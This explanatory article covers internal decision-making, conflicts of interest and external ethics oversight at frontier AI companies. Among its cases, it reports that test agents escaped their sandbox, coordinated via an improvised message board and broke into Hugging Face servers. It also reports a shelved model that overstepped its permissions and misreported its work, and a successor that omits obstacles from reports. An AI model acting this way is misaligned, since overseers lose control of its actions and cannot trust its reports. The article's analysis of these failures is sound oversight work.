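# Transparency and independent ethics oversight of AI projects inside companies

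## How decisions about an unreleased AI system are made inside a company

Independent oversight of an AI project means that people who do not answer to the company's management examine what the company is building and have some influence over what it does next. Transparency, which usually accompanies it, means telling outsiders what the company has built, tested and found. Both respond to a conflict of interest. The executives who judge whether a new AI system is safe enough to use usually also answer to investors for the money it will earn, and this interest in profit tends to distort their judgment about safety, even if no one acts wrongly.

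The conflict matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies make many of their important decisions about a new product months before the public hears of it, under rules they largely wrote themselves. OpenAI has published a good part of its rules, so its systems are among the easier ones to follow from start to finish.

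### From research idea to release

A new system begins as a proposal for a larger model (the program at the core of an AI product) or a new way of training one. Research leaders and senior executives decide whether to give the project a share of the company's computing power, which is expensive and scarce. Outsiders normally don't know about this decision, and safety reviewers don't yet have anything to test.

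The company then trains the model, which first learns patterns from very large amounts of text and other data. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and behaviour that earns a high score is strengthened. The company's research leadership decides whether to continue, enlarge or stop a run. OpenAI argued only in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind, and it called the full version of the idea aspirational. People outside the company learn of decisions at this stage when it chooses to announce them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release.

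During and after training, staff test what the model can do and compare the results with the company's safety framework. This published document sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and a model with "Critical" capability opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the panel's members and chair, and may decide without the panel's involvement. OpenAI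 said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to bring training and deployment together.

Outside evaluators sometimes join at the testing stage. Under its framework, OpenAI brings them in when it judges that a deployment warrants it and when suitable help is available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

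A company may already be using an AI system before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Internally deployed systems do work such as writing the company's software or running experiments for the next model. Employees often use versions with weaker safeguards than the public will get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. They can also connect a system to code and servers that a customer's chatbot would not reach.

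It is hard to establish from outside who approves an AI system for internal use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies have become more open about public releases, but far less is known about how they decide on internal use. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, developers will first use the most advanced future systems internally, and governance of that use appeared to be absent. OpenAI has since filled part of the gap, at least on paper. Its 2025 framework already covered major agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) even when only employees use them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves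 to the next stage. However, the document states only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations.

A product on the market generates complaints from users, tests by academics and coverage in the press. Internal use generates none of these, so regulators depend on what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper compared the main rules as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | What the authorities learn about internal use | What is missing |
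|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Underlying test data; independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Underlying test data; independent verification; protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level safety framework; reports of serious incidents at any stage | The detailed model report, which falls due only when a model goes on the market |

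Other dangerous industries work differently. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before and during testing.

Release is the step outsiders know best. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). For a major launch, the company publishes what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, though it may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. Developers usually put such findings in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. After release, customers, academics and rivals can examine the product themselves.

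### What the board owes, and to whom

The chief executive reports to the board of directors, which shareholders usually elect. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and supervises management, but it does not run projects. Directors typically meet several times a year and get most of their information from the managers they supervise, so they can question a training run only if somebody has told them about it.

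Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the benefit of those whose affairs they control. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, this duty has two main parts. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. A board may therefore hold back a profitable AI system for safety reasons if it can connect the delay to the company's long-term interests. It has much the same protection if it decides to release the system.

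Directors' duty of loyalty also includes a modest duty to monitor the company. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A shareholder could make a similar argument against an AI company's directors if they never asked about dangerous tests. But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public harmed by an AI system may sue the company but generally cannot sue its directors for breach of fiduciary duty.

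The position is somewhat different in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic has this form, and so has OpenAI's main operating company since its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware law requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. This gives directors firmer legal ground for sacrificing profit for safety but does little to make them do so, because the statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, generally those who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares.

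### Who may look in from outside

Because neither management nor an ordinary board answers directly to the public, reformers have proposed several kinds of outside body. People often confuse the names of these bodies.

An external ethics committee is a standing group, mostly of people from outside the company, that reviews projects against stated ethical or safety aims. The company can ignore the committee's decisions if they are advisory but must carry them out if they are binding. A trust or nonprofit owner has power through its shares or its right to choose directors, which it is supposed to use for a public purpose. It influences who runs the company but does not have to review individual projects.

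An outside evaluator is an organisation, not owned by the developer, that examines the developer's AI systems or safety practices, usually by running its own tests. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside evaluators access inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor checks whether the company did what a standard, a law or its own policy required, and gives a formal opinion. A regulator is a public authority that can demand information or impose penalties without the company's consent, within the limits of the law that gives it those powers.

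### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and it had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products.

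The intrusion involved two models, the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that drove most of it. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, as the company explained in an update to its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026).

In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity connected with the same board. On-call staff investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

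The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI asked to examine part of the episode, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and got into accounts on four other online services.

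Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, which did not know either, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, about a week after the intrusion peaked, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day. California sued OpenAI over the episode in November. The Los Angeles Times covered the case in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

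A review at the point of release could not have prevented this harm, because it happened during the testing that is supposed to provide evidence for such a review. A committee that examined only forthcoming products would not have considered the prototype. Employees on call made the most important decision on 27 June, while the published procedure dealt mainly with recommendations to the chief executive about deployment. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used software tools.

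OpenAI's own staff saw the alert and misjudged it, and the company conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response only "with the benefit of hindsight". An outside evaluator might have misjudged the alert too, but none had the chance to review it. The first people outside OpenAI to see what its agents were doing were those defending the servers under attack.

OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company under commercial pressure therefore has an ongoing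 reason to reduce safeguards long before it has a product to sell, when few outsiders would notice.

How much an overseer can influence decisions about an unreleased AI system depends on who appoints and pays it, what it can see and how early, what it can say in public without the company's permission, and what it can stop. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, the company's Safety Advisory Group sees a great deal, including test results and safeguard plans for unreleased models. But the company's leadership picks the group's members and receives its recommendations, the framework gives it no right to publish on its own, and it cannot block a launch.

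## When profit from a discovery conflicts with safety

Much of the vocabulary for conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where a doctor may take fees from the company whose drug she prescribes.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

In a widely used definition from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson describes a conflict of interest as a situation in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is what the job exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, treats most secondary interests as legitimate unless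 they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Conflict-of-interest rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition.

Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, focuses more on the relationship between two parties. He says a person has a conflict of interest if someone else relies on their judgment and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with it.

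An AI company does not obviously fit either definition. The directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, so profit is close to being their primary interest, and the public has not asked them to judge anything on its behalf. The legal scholar Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that "conflict of interest" already had a clear meaning in law and public policy before Thompson's version spread. In law, a conflict normally requires an obligation to serve somebody else.

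The leading AI companies have largely taken on an obligation to exercise judgment on the public's behalf. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before offering shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. A developer that makes this kind of commitment, or publishes a safety framework, has told the public that it accepts this obligation. For a company that had promised nothing, "externality", the economists' word for a harm that falls on outsiders, might fit better.

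A conflict of interest differs from bias, misconduct and disagreement about risk. Suppose a research director who owns shares in her company must decide whether a new model is safe to release. She already has a conflict of interest, whatever she concludes. She is biased only if the shares sway her judgment, which can happen without her noticing. She commits misconduct if she breaks a rule, for example by hiding a bad test result. If she judges the model safe but a colleague with no shares thinks the same results show it is too dangerous, the two may simply disagree, as experts often do when the evidence is limited.

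The National Academies gives two reasons why it does not work to judge people accused of a conflict of interest by their actual decisions, which is what they often ask critics to do. First, outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and trying would be intrusive. Second, most of the people affected cannot assess the decision, and the experts who can may have to wait until the damage has happened. Both reasons apply fairly strongly to an unreleased AI system, because hardly anyone outside the company has seen the tests.

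Rules against conflicts of interest can also go too far. Fung and Thompson warn that regulators may miss conflicts that matter or count harmless ones, usually because they overlook the harm a prohibition does. Barring everyone with a financial stake in AI from safety reviews would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best.

### Employees' conflicts and the company's own

Employees' conflict comes from their own pay. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares or rights to shares, and a bonus may depend on launching a product on time. Someone who can sell shares soon after a successful launch keeps the gain even if an accident follows a year later. Stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, make the conflict worse. The holder's potential gain has no limit, but if the share price collapses, the holder loses only the option.

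When profit conflicts with safety, companies can keep people with large holdings out of the decision, stop tying bonuses to launch dates, or require staff to hold their shares for years.

However, none of these measures removes the company's own conflict of interest. Even if a developer paid all its safety reviewers fixed salaries, it would still need revenue to pay for computing power, and its managers would still have to find that revenue to keep their jobs. Hospitals and universities can often hand a decision to a colleague who has no stake in it, but a company can't do this when the whole organisation depends on the product.

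### When release pays

A simple calculation shows how a conflict between profit and safety can lead a company to bad decisions even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a company has a system ready and can either release it now or delay until it has fixed a danger. The delay would cost the company C. Releasing now brings a probability p of an accident that does harm H to the world as a whole, of which the company bears a share s through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

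The company's expected loss from releasing is therefore p × s × H. It prefers to release as long as this is smaller than the cost of delay, which means as long as

p < C / (sH)

Suppose delaying a release would cost a company $2 billion, and an accident would do $100 billion of harm. If the company bears 5 per cent of the harm, an accident costs it $5 billion, so it prefers to release while the probability of an accident is below 40 per cent. The threshold would be 4 per cent if it bore half the harm, and 2 per cent if it bore all of it. A company that bears 5 per cent of the harm will therefore accept risks between 2 and 40 per cent that it would refuse if it had to pay for all the damage.

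These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the company cares only about expected money, knows all the quantities, and can remove the danger completely by waiting. If waiting only reduces the danger, p stands for the reduction. The calculation also takes p as given, but in a real company the staff who estimate p work for the employer that wants to release. If the threshold is 4 per cent, a team that shades its estimate down from 6 per cent to 3 per cent changes the decision from delay to release.

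Delay doesn't always serve the public, because users lose from it too. Patients, for example, may wait an extra year for a medical tool. If users lose an amount U, the right threshold for society as a whole is (C + U) / H. If U is $3 billion, that threshold is 5 per cent. A company that bears 5 per cent of the harm, with its threshold of 40 per cent, is still far too willing to release. But a company that bears half the harm, with a threshold of 4 per cent, is now slightly too cautious.

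The share s tends to shrink as accidents get larger, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If an accident did $20 trillion of harm, a company worth $1 trillion could bear at most 5 per cent of it. Anthropic's filing mentions possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

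Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. This is roughly what one would expect. A prospectus exists to tell investors what they might lose, so it would not normally cover harm that the company would not bear.

If a rival is about to release a similar system, the same delay might cost $6 billion instead of $2 billion, because customers who switch may not come back.

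| Share of the harm the company bears | Release pays below this accident probability, with no rival (C = $2bn) | Release pays below this accident probability, with a rival about to release (C = $6bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Release pays at any probability |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 100% | 2% | 6% |

Most of the additional $4 billion goes to the rival, so it isn't a loss to the world. The company therefore has a reason to take too much risk even if it bears all of the harm. The rival's launch also weakens the argument for waiting, because one company's delay prevents less harm if an equally dangerous system will be on the market anyway.

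Both companies may be in this position, each hurrying because of the other. If both waited, neither would lose customers to the other, and C would fall back to $2 billion or less. Anthropic has used this reasoning. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* recounts that the company's chief scientist explained its weakened pledge to pause by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

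### Profit without a release

The calculation assumes that a company must release a system to profit from it. This is becoming less realistic, because a system that writes software and runs experiments can earn money for its developer without being released, by speeding up work on the next product. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and an internal system makes that work 20 per cent more productive, the system is worth about $2 billion a year even without paying customers.

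Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", the use of AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. By his reading, the company tells investors in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic expects to make money from this use of AI, but the same filing also warns investors about its dangers. CBS News quotes the filing as warning that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Progress could also go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

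OpenAI classes the ability to improve AI systems as a risk in its safety framework. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, is the company's first public release to reach the "High" level for this ability. Before letting staff use the model more widely in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments. It also built a central system called Control Room that monitors the tasks its models carry out and can stop them. These precautions are substantial, but OpenAI chose and operates them itself.

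Overseers should examine a company's internal use of an AI system as well as its release. A company that already profits from using a system internally can more easily postpone its release, and it may get credit for caution while employees keep using the system in riskier ways. A committee would therefore have to begin its review when staff first get access, and it would need to know how much computing power the system uses inside the company and which code and servers it can reach.

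### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

A contract can make billions of dollars depend on a technical judgment about an AI system. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which first invested in it in 2019, had a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI created AGI, the clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from never accepting that it had arrived. Both companies had a large financial interest in this judgment, which also matters for safety.

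Under revised terms that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its own cloud service, until AGI arrived. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. But Microsoft's licence to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end all of Microsoft's access.

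The October agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. That research included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so the two companies evidently thought access to such models was worth negotiating over.

The panel might have been a useful safeguard, but the announcement did not explain who would appoint or pay its members, what evidence they would see, or whether they would publish their reasons.

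In April 2026, six months later, the companies removed most of the decisions the panel would have made. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft can now tell what it is owed without working out whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

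A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty, without "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". OpenAI also said it was winding down the transfer of its most advanced research, apart from what Microsoft needs to sell products. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the panel. It is unclear whether the panel still formally exists, but no payment or licence the companies have described now depends on it.

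About four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. By September, the slogan had no apparent effect on the contract. Removing the financial stakes dealt with the contractual conflict more thoroughly than the panel could have, since neither company now gains under the agreement by declaring AGI too early or refusing to acknowledge it. But it also removed the only arrangement under which outside experts would have checked a claim of AGI, and OpenAI can still benefit from making that claim to customers and investors.

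### AlphaFold 3

A company can sometimes profit more from keeping a discovery secret than from releasing it. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Alphabet, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. The system predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper described the method but did not include the code, which *Nature* normally expects authors to share. Outside scientists could use a free web server with a daily limit, a restricted choice of small molecules and a ban on commercial use. Isomorphic held the commercial rights, and in January it had signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to nearly $3 billion.

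Hundreds of researchers signed a letter protesting that other scientists could not properly check the work or build on it. *Nature* defended its exception, and its editor mentioned biosecurity as one factor that may affect such decisions. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so in November 2024, but academics had to request the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) and could use them only for non-commercial work.

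DeepMind may have had both commercial and security reasons for holding back the code. Outsiders had no way to tell how much each counted, though the terms of access give some indication. A ban on commercial use mostly excludes potential competitors of Isomorphic, and would do little to stop someone who wanted to cause harm. Asking academics to apply for the weights offers some protection against misuse. But in the same month, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, a comparable system that companies may use freely, so whatever security DeepMind's restrictions provided did not last long.

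*Nature* had more leverage than most outsiders, because it could have refused to publish without the code. It published anyway, and DeepMind changed its plans only after scientists complained in public.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that companies do not always put profit before safety. The company confirmed it on 28 September 2026, when many people expected an October launch. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said that the model was better than earlier ones in some respects. But Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reported that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions and permissions, or tell users accurately enough what kind of work it had done. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that "there's always a trade-off"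 in safety and alignment (making a system behave as its developers intend).

The decision must have put OpenAI at some commercial disadvantage, since it was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers and needed to raise money. By November it was seeking new funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

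Still, there are reasons to think this delay cost OpenAI little. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. The Hugging Face intrusion had also brought OpenAI under close scrutiny, so it could expect to bear an unusually large share of the cost of another failure. If the delay cost $200 million and OpenAI expected to bear a fifth of a $100 billion harm, releasing the model would be profitable only if the probability of an accident was below 1 per cent. The defect was also a commercial problem, since few businesses want an AI agent that exceeds its authority and reports poorly on its work. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI will give up a launch when the cost is moderate and a recent incident has drawn attention to the danger. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would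 do if a rival were about to take its customers.

GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly fix the problem. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the new model omits obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. This resembles one of the faults OpenAI cited for shelving GPT-6.1, but the comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than the shelved model. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause. It launched the new model at a price 20 per cent below that of GPT-6 Astra, a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading.

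OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the regression. But its own staff set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed and decided that GPT-6.2 was good enough to sell.

### When reputation and liability protect the public

Many people in business would reply that a company has every reason to be careful, because an unsafe product ruins its reputation, brings lawsuits and drives customers away. In the calculation above, these pressures raise s, the share of the harm that the company bears. Raising s from 5 to 50 per cent lowers the threshold from 40 to 4 per cent.

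Anthropic has told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In April 2026, the company judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that this unusual stance could pay off in the long run. If so, caution also served Anthropic's commercial interest, which is good for the public but makes Mythos a weak test of what the company would sacrifice for safety.

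A study of 52 listed American companies, described in Just Security, found that share prices were steadier at companies with formal accountability structures for risks to society. That may reassure investors, but well-run companies may be more likely to have both these structures and steady share prices. Steady share prices are also a poor measure of public safety.

Reputation and liability best deter companies from causing harm when the harm appears quickly, people can trace it to one company, and the victims can sue or take their business elsewhere. A chatbot losing a business client's files meets all three conditions. The company must also be rich enough to pay for the damage it might do.

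These pressures are much weaker for the harms that worry AI safety researchers most. The damage from a very large accident could exceed the company's entire value. Harm spread across millions of people may give none of them a strong reason to sue, and customers cannot punish risky internal use that they don't know about. Damage to reputation also spreads beyond the company responsible. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News. Some of the damage from a careless developer's accident would therefore fall on its competitors, including careful ones.

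### Why disclosure does not remove a conflict

CEBE's *Conflict of interest* summarises the usual advice, which is to avoid conflicts if possible. Anyone who can't should disclose the conflict to the people concerned and, where possible, withdraw from the decision. An AI company cannot avoid needing revenue and can hardly withdraw from decisions about its own products, so it is left with disclosure, which is a weak remedy.

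*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest. Some participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more for closer guesses. Others, who had a better look at the jar, advised them. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Other advisers earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this incentive.

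Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed to the guessers, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to correct for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have felt morally free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, while others may have inflated their advice because they expected the guessers to discount it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The psychologist Sunita Sah published a replication of this work in 2019, which a database of replications records as successful. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed how people used the advice. They did not discount it more when they knew about the conflict.

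In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, and that in some of them feedback, sanctions or social norms reduce the harmful effects. But they argue that disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

Competition may also help. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) describes an experimental market in which advisers with reputations to protect helped clients estimate the value of a jar of coins. It concludes that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But clients can only reward honesty if they eventually learn how good the advice was. Somebody who guesses how much a jar holds can soon find out the answer, whereas the public may never learn how close an AI system came to causing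 an accident.

Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Deck and Tracy cite research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. But under a 2012 federal law, the average payment from drug companies to doctors hardly changed, and the companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

The public has the same difficulty as the people guessing in the coin-jar experiment, although a decision about a frontier AI model is very different and a company is not a single adviser. If a developer admits that it will profit from a launch and puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 per cent, readers know that they should distrust the figure but cannot tell whether the true one is 2 per cent or 20. Don Moore, one of the experimenters, concluded in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people should look harder at eliminating conflicts instead of merely disclosing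 them. A company that has to sell its discoveries cannot eliminate this conflict, but it can let people with no stake in the launch see the test results and make their own estimate.

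## How an external ethics committee is set up and what powers it needs

An external ethics committee gives people with no stake in a launch a standing role in reviewing it. Medicine has used such committees for decades, but an AI company has to settle most of the details itself. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, groups these details into five choices: the committee's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

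### Responsibilities

A committee can advise the directors on strategy, including research priorities, partnerships and new investors. This lets it influence projects early, when they are easy to change, but directors who care mainly about profit can ignore general advice. Reviewing each release or publication gives the committee a say at a more decisive moment, but a system can do harm before that review, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

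The committee could also help assess a particular model's risks, by looking for dangers that staff have missed or by commissioning outside tests. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may then work less carefully because they rely on the committee. Reviewing the company's risk management as a whole could uncover wider faults, but it takes time and specialist knowledge that part-time members often lack. It also adds little if the company already has good internal auditors.

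Many companies have published ethical principles, and a committee could interpret them. It might decide, for example, that releasing an easily misused model would break a promise to "be socially beneficial". This helps only if the company takes its principles seriously.

Finally, a committee could hear from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer finds a severe flaw and her manager threatens to fire her if she mentions it. She could tell committee members, who are already bound by confidentiality, without going to the press. However, she would have to trust them, and a committee that handled her case badly could leave her worse off.

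One committee can combine several of these roles. The committee most directly addresses the conflict between profit and safety by reviewing individual projects, and contact with whistleblowers helps it learn about projects that managers have not reported.

### Legal structure

The members of an internal committee are employees, so they know how the company works and can learn a lot from informal conversations with colleagues. But senior managers can close the committee at any time, and members who oppose a profitable project risk their careers.

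An external committee is a separate legal body under contract to the company, so managers cannot simply dissolve it, and the contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions. It could also work for several companies, which would spread the cost and build up expertise. If it held rival developers to the same standard, each would have less reason to fear losing customers by being careful, although competition authorities might object to a joint timetable. Its main disadvantages are that outsiders take longer to understand the company and depend on what it shares with them. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept this much outside control.

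Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has a more elaborate structure. Meta funds a trust, which has set up a company that hires the staff and signs the members' contracts, according to the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025). Members therefore do not work for Meta, but the separation is incomplete because Meta appointed the trustees.

### Membership

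A company can choose the first members itself or ask a formation committee to do it. Members can then choose their own successors, which protects their independence but may produce a closed group of like-minded people. If the company keeps the power to appoint, it can change the committee's direction over a few years without dismissing anyone. At the Oversight Board, a committee of members proposes candidates, the full board votes on them, and managers of the separate company make the formal appointments.

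The boards that Schuett and colleagues listed in 2023 had between 7 and 22 members. A larger committee can handle more cases and include more kinds of expertise, but it has more trouble reaching agreement. One member's conflict of interest does more harm on a small committee. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler and Basl, 2019) recommends combining technical, ethical and legal experts with specialists in the field where the company will use the technology, and sometimes members of the public. For frontier AI, technical experts may be the hardest to find, since many work for the developers or hope to.

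Directors listen more to senior committee members, but senior people have less time for the work. Full-time members could examine a complicated project properly, but they would cost more, and most qualified people have other jobs.

Rules on removing members matter as much as rules on appointing them, because a member who can be removed over an unwelcome decision is hardly independent. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. The Oversight Board's original charter, which Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reproduces in part, let trustees remove members for misconduct but not for their decisions about content.

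### Decision-making

Committees normally vote, so their rules must state how many votes a decision needs and whether the majority is of all members or only of those present. The rules must also set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. A very high quorum or majority makes it hard for the committee to act. The Oversight Board requires more than half its members for a quorum and decides by a majority of those present. It forbids proxy votes, in which one member votes for another, and does not let members abstain when deciding cases.

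The committee also needs the power to call its own meetings. If only the company can call them, the committee cannot respond to an emergency that the company would prefer to handle alone. The Oversight Board's lead co-chair, or a majority of its members, can call a special meeting. Members normally get eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, but the board can waive the two days' notice if an emergency is imminent.

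Sandler and Basl suggest keeping individual votes anonymous to protect members from pressure. But then the public can't tell whether the members a company chose always vote its way. Committees must also decide whether to publish a single report or let dissenting members write their own.

### Resources

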